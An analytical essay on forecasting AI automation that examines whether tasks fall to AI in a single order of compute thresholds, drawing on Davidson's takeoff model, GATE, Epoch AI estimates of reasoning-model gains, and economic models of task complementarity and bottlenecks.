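A single order returns if the inputs always grow along the same path. Suppose that each extra order of magnitude (OOM) of compute comes with half an OOM of data. Starting from (26, 1), a developer reaches 10³ hours of recordings at 10³⁰ FLOP, so task A has a threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP on this path. Task B has a threshold of 10²⁸ and comes first. If each OOM of compute came with two OOMs of data instead, A's threshold would be 10²⁷ and A would come first. On any given path, a task's threshold is

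*θ* = max(compute it needs, compute at which the path reaches the data it needs).

The path can bend, and growth along it can speed up or stall, without changing the order of the tasks. But to predict that order, a forecaster has to know the path in advance. AI as a whole has always followed some path, so in hindsight the tasks will always seem to have had a single order. For a single order to hold, all developers also have to follow the same path. Otherwise, one could reach (28, 1) while another reaches (26, 3).

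The inputs grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The inputs would still follow a single path if the ratio between their growth rates stayed the same, but developers change that ratio. OpenAI did so when it put more effort into post-training for GPT-5 and used less training compute than for GPT-4.5. Someone who had extended the earlier path would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute.

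### The reviewer's two axes

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the review of Davidson's work, places tasks on two axes. The horizontal axis is the ability a person needs for the task, or roughly the lowest IQ at which people can do it. The vertical axis is how hard the task is for machines *relative to* people, whereas one axis of Narayanan's plot is simply how hard a task is for AI. On the reviewer's axes, multiplying long numbers in one's head would be far to the right and very low, folding a shirt far to the left and high, and surgery high and to the right.

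The reviewer expects automation to start in the bottom left corner and finish in the top right, which should take longer than moving from left to right alone. If, for example, the human range covers 2 OOMs of compute, the relative difficulty for machines covers 4, and the two add up, then going from corner to corner takes 6 OOMs. Davidson's comparisons between brains measure only the human range, so the reviewer treats them as a possibly very loose lower bound.

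If more compute overcomes both kinds of difficulty, we can add the two coordinates and rank tasks in a single order again. A task that needs two orders of magnitude more compute for human ability and none for relative difficulty would tie with one that needs the reverse. But if compute mainly raises general ability, while data and better robots reduce the extra difficulty for machines, the two coordinates need different inputs and the order is only partial. The reviewer doesn't choose between these possibilities, but the second seems more accurate for folding shirts, at least with current methods.

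The picture also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. The reviewer argues that scaled-up primate brains might overtake people at nearly everything within a factor of about two in size, because they are built so much like ours. AI is built differently, so it will probably become useful in many areas before it overtakes people in all of them. The reviewer admits that this isn't conclusive, because AI might become good enough in some areas to make up for its weaknesses elsewhere, much as people have overcome being slower than cheetahs.

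### Replacing training with inference

The lists assume that a surplus of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. For training and inference compute, it often can. *GATE* combines the two in one formula:

*C*(total) = *C*(training) × *ι*^(1/*m*).

Here *ι* is the inference compute a model uses on a task, as a multiple of the usual amount, and *m* is the exchange rate from earlier, 1 to 2 OOMs of inference compute for one OOM of training compute. Using 100 times the usual inference compute is therefore equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

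*GATE* uses the same *m* and the same maximum *ι* for every task, so extra inference lowers every training threshold by the same factor and the ranking of tasks stays the same. Using the same exchange rate between training and inference for every task is therefore a second way to produce a single ranking when tasks need several inputs.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) is the source of the exchange rate between training and inference compute. It covers several techniques, including pruning, which removes parts of a trained model so that it takes less compute to run, and having the model reason in writing before it answers. According to *GATE*, most single techniques can shift at most one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. Going beyond that requires a larger training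 run. The reviewer calculated a maximum of about three orders of magnitude. Davidson's model had this exchange switched off, which the reviewer considered a serious problem because the results are so sensitive to it.

Later work roughly agrees with this rate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that one OOM of inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, but it also relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a more independent check. To score 70% on GPQA's hardest questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 111,300. MIRI calls this 1.4 OOMs, though the token counts give about 1.2, and both figures are within the range. The difference in inference compute may be smaller, because models trained with less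 compute are usually smaller and need fewer operations per token.

All this supports the rate as an average. But Villalobos and Atkinson found "significant variation between techniques and domains" (quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*) and declined to give precise general figures.

That variation can reorder tasks. Suppose that with ordinary inference, working out where a photograph was taken needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training and solving a contest problem in mathematics needs 10²⁷. If *m* is 1 for the mathematics problem and longer reasoning doesn't help with the photograph, a hundred times more inference lowers the mathematics threshold to 10²⁵ and leaves the other at 10²⁶. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP of training that answers immediately can then locate the photograph but not solve the problem, while a model with 10²⁵ FLOP that reasons for a long time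 can solve the problem but not locate the photograph. Two tasks change places when the one with the higher threshold gains more from the extra inference and the difference in gains exceeds the original gap between the thresholds. Here the gains differ by 2 OOMs and the thresholds by 1.

Extra inference also costs money every time the task is done, unlike extra training. Davidson mostly ignores the cost of running AI because he estimates that renting enough chips to match a brain cost only about $10 an hour. If a task took a hundred times that much computation, the AI would cost about $1,000 an hour. Most employers would rather pay a person, so AI would be able to do the task well before it was worth automating.

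### What gained most from reasoning

The best evidence on unequal gains comes from models trained to reason at length, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. This training uses reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with answers that a program can check. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much it was worth on different benchmarks:

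1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of ordinary models, to show how scores rise with training compute.
2. Take the score of a reasoning model and read off how much compute an ordinary model would have needed for it.
3. Divide by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

The resulting *compute-equivalent gain* of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA. Across the science and mathematics tests with enough data, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 and centred on about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its longest reasoning was four times as large on a mathematics contest as on GPQA. This difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude is enough to reverse the order of two tasks whose thresholds were half an order of magnitude apart.

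Reasoning models were hardly better than ordinary ones at some tasks, such as writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken (GeoBench). These seem to be exceptions, as only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the rest rose by more than five percentage points. But benchmarks tend to have short, checkable answers, so they probably include too many of the tasks that reasoning helps.

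The gains come from both training and longer answers, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of Claude's gains to each. Epoch AI also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and the training data may have included some of the test questions. The exact multiples are therefore very uncertain, but the contrast between mathematics and GeoBench is much harder to attribute to these problems.

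Epoch AI concludes that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark. It thinks that reasoning models probably benefited when answers were easy to check and that weak vision probably held them back, but both explanations have exceptions. Reasoning models improved on one test that involves images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers, although GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and probably had more training compute.

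Physical tasks are harder to compare. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that o1-preview, an early version of o1, reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors in a programming contest, up from GPT-4o's 11th. It also reports that training a robot model to reason improved its performance by roughly 8%. The programming gain looks much larger, but percentiles and percentage improvements are different units, so these figures only hint that reasoning helps more with programming.

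The gain from reinforcement learning may depend on how good the model already is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, points out that a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes. If it solves one problem in 20, a thousand attempts will produce about 50 successes. If it solves one in 10,000, they will probably produce none. Forethought cites work in which small models level off far below larger ones after such training, but calls the evidence suggestive, and no one has measured how the gain grows with compute. If the gain does depend on existing ability, reinforcement learning would help most with tasks that models can already do occasionally, and would widen the gap between those tasks and ones at which models always fail.

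*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this kind of training, along with the ability to process images and sound, among changes that no efficiency factor really captures. This is clearly right about images, because a model that accepts only text can't look at a photograph, however much compute is used to train it. For reasoning, Epoch AI did calculate factors, but they were different for each benchmark.

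### Software gains that depend on scale

Effective compute has a problem even if we ignore particular tasks and look only at how well a model predicts text. Multiplying training compute by a software factor makes sense if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) supported that assumption. It found that better network designs for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition reduced the error but didn't make it fall any faster as training data increased.

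The reviewer of Davidson's report disagrees. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers described earlier relies on *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), which trained both kinds of network to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands. Part of the error is unavoidable and the same for both. The rest is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers, so halving it takes about 64 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 34 times as much for a transformer.

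The reviewer cites these exponents correctly. Droppo and Elibol also say that LSTMs are better at small sizes and that transformers will eventually be more efficient. They don't state where the two are equal in compute, and the reviewer's figure of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is a reading from their graph. Combining it with the exponents gives the transformer's advantage at any scale:

LSTM compute / transformer compute = (transformer compute / 3.5 × 10¹⁸)^0.18.

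| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.35 |
| 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 10 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | about 1,400 |

Which algorithm is better therefore depends on how much compute the developer has. A forecaster who measured the transformer's advantage at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed it stayed constant would underestimate the advantage at 10³⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 150. The reviewer suggests that three future breakthroughs of this kind could raise that factor to several million.

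A few small speech models are weak evidence for these estimates. The last row of the table lies more than 17 OOMs above the point where the two curves meet, and a small error in either exponent would greatly change that row. Droppo and Elibol also left open whether a lower prediction error makes a speech model more useful.

Newer experiments with text support the direction of the argument, though not the crossing point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at a high level of error and 29 times as much at a lower one. The exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, a proportionally larger difference than for speech. The two fitted curves, if extended, meet at around 10¹³ FLOP, which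 is below the range tested, so the transformer was ahead throughout that range.

Most other improvements they tested helped by a small factor that was about the same at every scale. Restoring several older components to a modern transformer changed its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. The other large gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute between model size and data as DeepMind's Chinchilla project recommended.

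Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements since 2012 together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 (3.5 OOMs), but perhaps by only 20 (1.3 OOMs) at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A large company would thus gain far more from the same algorithms than someone with a very small budget. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that the transformer alone contributed a factor of between 3 and 46, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that such factors have no fixed value unless the scale is stated.

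Their estimate of 3,360 is very uncertain. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. They acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so LSTMs might scale better than they seemed to. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale held up better than the estimate of the gain's size.

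The rate of software progress also depends on which algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Forethought thinks this constant factor of two is probably wrong, because two other studies found larger gains that increase with compute. It also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was low but hurt when it was high. *GATE* acknowledges that its version of effective compute doesn't capture differences between scales.

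None of this changes the order of tasks by itself, because the order changes only when an algorithm helps with some tasks more than others, as reasoning did.

Software gains that depend on scale may even make a single ranking of tasks more plausible, because they tie software progress to compute. Forethought reports an extrapolation in which algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If so, compute and software have to some extent advanced together, and a forecaster has one fewer independent input to consider. Recordings of people loading dishwashers are still a separate input, because a larger data centre doesn't produce them.

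## What a broken ordering does to forecasts

A forecast of how much work AI will automate doesn't always depend on which tasks AI masters first. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, with compute thresholds from 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ FLOP. The table shows two of the 3,628,800 ways to match the tasks with the thresholds.

| Threshold | Order 1 | Order 2 | Share AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | translation | surgery | 10% |
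| 10²⁸ FLOP | bookkeeping | plumbing | 20% |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | AI research | translation | 30% |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | legal advice | nursing | 40% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | design | tutoring | 50% |
| 10³² FLOP | tutoring | bookkeeping | 60% |
| 10³³ FLOP | cooking | legal advice | 70% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | nursing | design | 80% |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | plumbing | AI research | 90% |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | surgery | cooking | 100% |

At 10³⁰ FLOP, AI can do 40% of the tasks under either ordering, but translation is the only task it can do under both. Forecasting this percentage requires only the distribution of compute thresholds, so an automation function doesn't need to rank named tasks.

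In *GATE*, all tasks contribute to output in the same way, and by default workers can move freely from automated tasks to the others, so reordering the tasks would change nothing in the model.

The result changes if some tasks count for more than others. Davidson weights tasks by what people earn from them. Suppose nursing accounts for 28% of all pay and each of the other nine tasks for 8%. At 10³⁰ FLOP, AI can then do 32% of the work by pay in Order 1 and 52% in Order 2.

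### The last few tasks

Economic models of automation usually treat tasks as complements, which means that plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant that can cook unlimited meals still needs someone to serve them. *GATE* expresses this with a parameter *ρ*, which is below zero for complements. If *ρ* is −1, the combined output of ten tasks is their harmonic mean,

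10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀),

where each *x* is the amount of one task.

Suppose ten workers each produce one unit of a different task, so combined output is 1. AI then supplies unlimited amounts of eight tasks, and the workers split evenly between the other two, producing five units of each. The eight automated tasks add nothing to the sum in the brackets, so output rises to 10 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 25. When AI takes over a ninth task, all ten workers move to the last one, and output rises to 10 / (1/10) = 100.

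In general, if a share *u* of tasks still needs people, output per unit of labour is

*u*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

times what it was before automation, or 1/*u*² when *ρ* is −1. Going from two remaining tasks to one thus quadruples output, which is as large a proportional gain as automating the first five.

These gains depend heavily on whether the workers can move. They also depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A *ρ* of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, their study of automation and growth.

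| Tasks left out of ten | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |

Output also depends on which task is last. In Order 2 it is cooking, which most displaced workers could learn fairly quickly, so output might come close to the figure for workers who move. In Order 1 it is surgery, which a bookkeeper can't learn in a few months, so output would stay near the lower figure for years. AI can do 90% of tasks in both cases, but with a σ of 0.5 output could differ by a factor of up to ten. *GATE* can represent workers who move freely or workers who never move, but not workers who can move into cooking and not into surgery.

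The evidence for strong complementarity is indirect. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because most studies find that machines and labour are complements, and because the elasticities in those studies should be upper limits for σ. They also note that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this fall if extra computing is soon limited by shortages of other things, but it doesn't show how easily AI labour at one task could replace human labour at another.

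The last tasks that AI takes over also affect who gets the income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example with one cognitive task and one physical task, which count equally towards output. Matching an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP for the cognitive task and 10²¹ for the physical one. AI takes over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92 years. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income.

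The dates are wrong because Bara puts the world's AI computing at 10²² FLOP per year, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a single H100 chip performs in a year. Bara seems to have used an estimate in FLOP per second as a yearly total. With the units corrected, AI could take over the cognitive task immediately and the physical one in about six years.

The workers' income share of one half equals the weight of the task that still needs people and doesn't depend on these dates. If that task had a weight of 20%, workers would receive 20%. Bara's formula assumes a σ of 1. With the lower σ that Jones and Tonetti use, workers would eventually receive nearly all income if some essential tasks could never be automated.

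*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks, which economists call weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth can't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of them. Jones adds that weak links may bring harm sooner even as they delay the benefits, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. Forecasting when AI could help a criminal attack the financial system requires knowing when it will master hacking, and the share of all tasks it can do is a poor guide to that.

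Davidson used to give bottlenecks more weight, but in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* he argues that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would greatly speed up AI research and attract investment, so the last 10% would soon follow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a newer growth model by Davidson and others in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Davidson's argument about the last 10% is persuasive for tasks that better algorithms can solve, but weaker for a task that requires ten years of medical trials. It also depends on AI having already automated AI research.

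### Early or late AI research

AI research is third in Order 1 and ninth in Order 2. Suppose effective compute starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and grows tenfold a year until AI can do AI research, then a thousandfold a year, a figure used only for illustration.

In Order 1, AI reaches the threshold for research after two years and crosses the remaining seven OOMs in another 2.3, so full automation takes 4.3 years. In Order 2, AI needs eight years to reach research and four more months to finish, or 8.3 years. Going from 20% of tasks to 100% takes 3.3 years in Order 1 and 7.3 in Order 2. Both orders have the same ten thresholds, so the distribution of thresholds is not enough to forecast the timeline once some tasks affect how fast compute grows.

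In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer asks Davidson whether AI research is more likely to be automated early or late. The reviewer says that Davidson's model overestimates the time from 20% to 100% if AI research is automated early, and underestimates it if late. Research seems to need deep understanding and creativity, which suggests late automation. But much of it is programming, computers can check many of the results, and it needs little physical work, which suggests early automation.

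Davidson expects AI research to be automated early. He adds that AI researchers know their own work best and face fewer legal barriers than hospitals do. His expectation seems right for programming but is less clearly right for deciding what to investigate, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful. Some parts of AI research may be automated much later than others, in which case the late parts would limit how much automating the early ones speeds up the research.

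### Why a smaller gap can delay full automation

When the *end* of the FLOP gap is fixed, a smaller gap means AI starts to speed up research later, which can delay full automation. Davidson finds that when the time between automating 20% and 100% of tasks shrinks by two years, full automation arrives three years later.

Suppose AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP to do every task and effective compute is now 10²⁸ FLOP. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by 2.5 orders of magnitude a year because AI helps with research and attracts investment.

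| FLOP gap | Threshold for 20% | Years to 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 OOM | 10³⁵ FLOP | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 |

With these illustrative growth rates, the trade-off matches Davidson's.

The result reverses if the *start* of the gap is held fixed. If AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP whatever the gap, a gap of 1 OOM leads to full automation after 2.4 years and a gap of 6 OOMs after 4.4 years. The result also depends on AI research being among the early tasks. If the first 20% were all translation and bookkeeping, and brought in no extra investment, growth would stay at 1 OOM a year and full automation would take eight years in both rows of the table. The reviewer calls the result counter-intuitive and asks Davidson to point it out wherever it comes up.

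Davidson's model also uses the gap between the thresholds for 20% and 100% of tasks to set the threshold for the first 5%, which it puts 9.5/7 of the gap below the requirement for all tasks. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, that is about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. If a forecaster raises the requirement to 10³⁹ FLOP because the hardest tasks seem harder, but leaves the threshold for 20% at 10³², the gap grows to 7 OOMs. The threshold for 5% then falls to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, about a twelfth of its previous value, even though the forecaster changed only the estimate for the hardest tasks.

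This could make sense if a wide gap meant that tasks were spread out all along one scale. It makes little sense if the forecaster raised the requirement because surgery needs better robots. The need for better robots has no bearing on how soon AI can do bookkeeping.

### What early tasks reveal about late ones

Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how little the early tasks may reveal. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They fit a curve to this history and then continue it in three ways:

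- Machines eventually do every task.
- The share that needs people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.
- People always do 3% of the tasks.

If automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth then explodes on the first path and falls to a low rate on the third. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, simulated income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

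The historical data are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti got the automated shares by querying ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. But better historical data wouldn't show which of the three paths is right, since the paths differ only in tasks that are not yet automated.

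A forecaster can predict later tasks from earlier ones more reliably if both depend on the same inputs, as short and long programming tasks probably do. Progress in automating plumbing may instead be limited by a lack of recordings of people handling pipes.

Companies may respond by collecting the missing data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents an economic model in which using machines for a task produces data that make them better at it. When tasks are complements, companies put more capital into the tasks with little data, because those tasks limit total output, and automation keeps spreading. When tasks substitute for each other easily enough, companies may put more capital into the tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may not spread beyond them.

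There is some reason to expect help for the last tasks to be automated, because automating a task becomes more valuable when it is a bottleneck. A forecaster who ranks tasks by the data available today could be wrong about any task that becomes valuable enough to collect data for.

### When a larger model can do less

An automation function never falls as compute grows, but the share of tasks that a *single* model can do might. Suppose an old model can do six of the ten tasks, and its successor, trained with ten times the compute, gains one task and loses two. The share falls from 60% to 50%. The comparisons of individual exam questions showed that successive models do lose some abilities, although a loss this large would be unusual.

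The strongest reply is that users can keep the old model for the two tasks its successor lost, so the two models together can do seven tasks. If every model remains available, the combined set of tasks can't shrink. Davidson's definition of AGI allows such combinations. Jones and Tonetti likewise assume that a task never goes back from machines to people, which they find plausible over periods of a decade or more.

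The reply fails if developers withdraw old models. A company that rents a model over the internet loses it when the developer stops offering it. In the example, losing the old model would lower the share from 70% to 50%. Companies with their own copy don't face this problem, and a developer could train a similar model again, probably at a lower cost. Withdrawal is therefore a serious problem for a company that relies on a particular model, but it affects a forecast of what AI could do only temporarily.

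Users also have to know which model to choose. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, both models solved 520, only the old one solved 80 and only the new one solved 130. Perfect choices would give 730 correct answers, compared with 650 for always using the new model. If users choose the right model for a share *q* of the 210 questions on which the two differ, they get

520 + 210*q*

correct answers. This beats always using the new model only if *q* is above about 62%. Choosing is easy when the old model is better at a whole kind of work, such as translation. It is much harder when the losses are scattered across questions that look alike. Users could ask both models and check the answers, but then they pay for two attempts and need a reliable way to tell which is right.

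Some tasks need several abilities in one system. A medical interpreter, for example, has to understand two languages and the medicine at once. If one model is fluent in both languages and another knows the medicine, neither can do the job alone, so a combined list of the tasks each can do won't include interpreting. The models could pass messages to each other, but this takes time and introduces errors, which can compound over a long consultation.

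So the reply works well for separate tasks with recognisable types, and is enough to justify a rising automation curve for them. It doesn't help with tasks that need a combination of abilities no single model has. It also can't be used to predict which task comes next, because a set of tasks that never shrinks can still grow in any order.

### Is one dimension close enough?

Forecasters can defend a single scale of difficulty as an approximation. One component accounts for most of the variation between models on many collections of benchmarks, and errors about individual tasks can cancel out.

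Suppose a forecaster thinks that 100 tasks all need the same amount of compute, but the true amounts are scattered around that prediction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude (OOM). The compute at which AI can do half of the tasks will typically be within about an eighth of an OOM of the prediction, but the last task will need about 2.5 OOMs more than predicted. If compute grows tenfold a year, the forecast of when AI can do half of the tasks will typically be off by a month or two, and the forecast of when it can do all of them will be about two and a half years too early.

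A single scale therefore approximates the middle of the process reasonably well but its end poorly. The errors must also be independent to cancel out. If 30 of the 100 tasks involve handling objects and the forecaster is too optimistic about robots, all 30 will come later than forecast.

Demirer and colleagues point out that most economic models of automation treat tasks as fixed and technologically independent, whereas in real workflows it can matter which tasks are next to each other. The reviewer of Davidson's report adds that AI will probably do valuable cognitive work that people could never do, which a ranking of human tasks leaves out. The reviewer also wants evidence that Davidson's model works, and suggests starting it in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the next ten years. This test would be useful but weak, because Davidson partly based his assumptions on those years.

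Davidson concedes that his one-dimensional model predicts a faster transition than he himself expects. He gives about a 40% chance that AI will take more than five years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%, mainly because AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others.

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have mostly dealt with the problem by allowing for more uncertainty. *GATE* lets users sample from a wide range of FLOP gaps. It can also model investors who are unsure which automation curve is right. The curves they consider agree at first, then level off at different shares of tasks automated. The true curve always reaches 100%, however, so users can study investors who doubt full automation but not a world in which those investors are right. Jones and Tonetti include such a world as one of their three paths.

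The AI Futures Project makes separate allowances for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Its 130-year time horizon for an automated coder leaves a lot of room for models that do better on tests than in a real job. Because its schedule also has to match AI's current effect on programmers' speed, a high benchmark score alone doesn't count as automation. These allowances are sensible, but they are judgements about programming and don't transfer directly to nursing or plumbing.

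Forecasters who are unsure how far apart the thresholds are should widen their range for the FLOP gap. This helps much less when a task depends on something other than compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, raising the largest plausible gap from 8 OOMs to 10 adds two years to the slowest forecast. If the last task needs robot hands that take twenty years to develop, the forecast will still be much too early.
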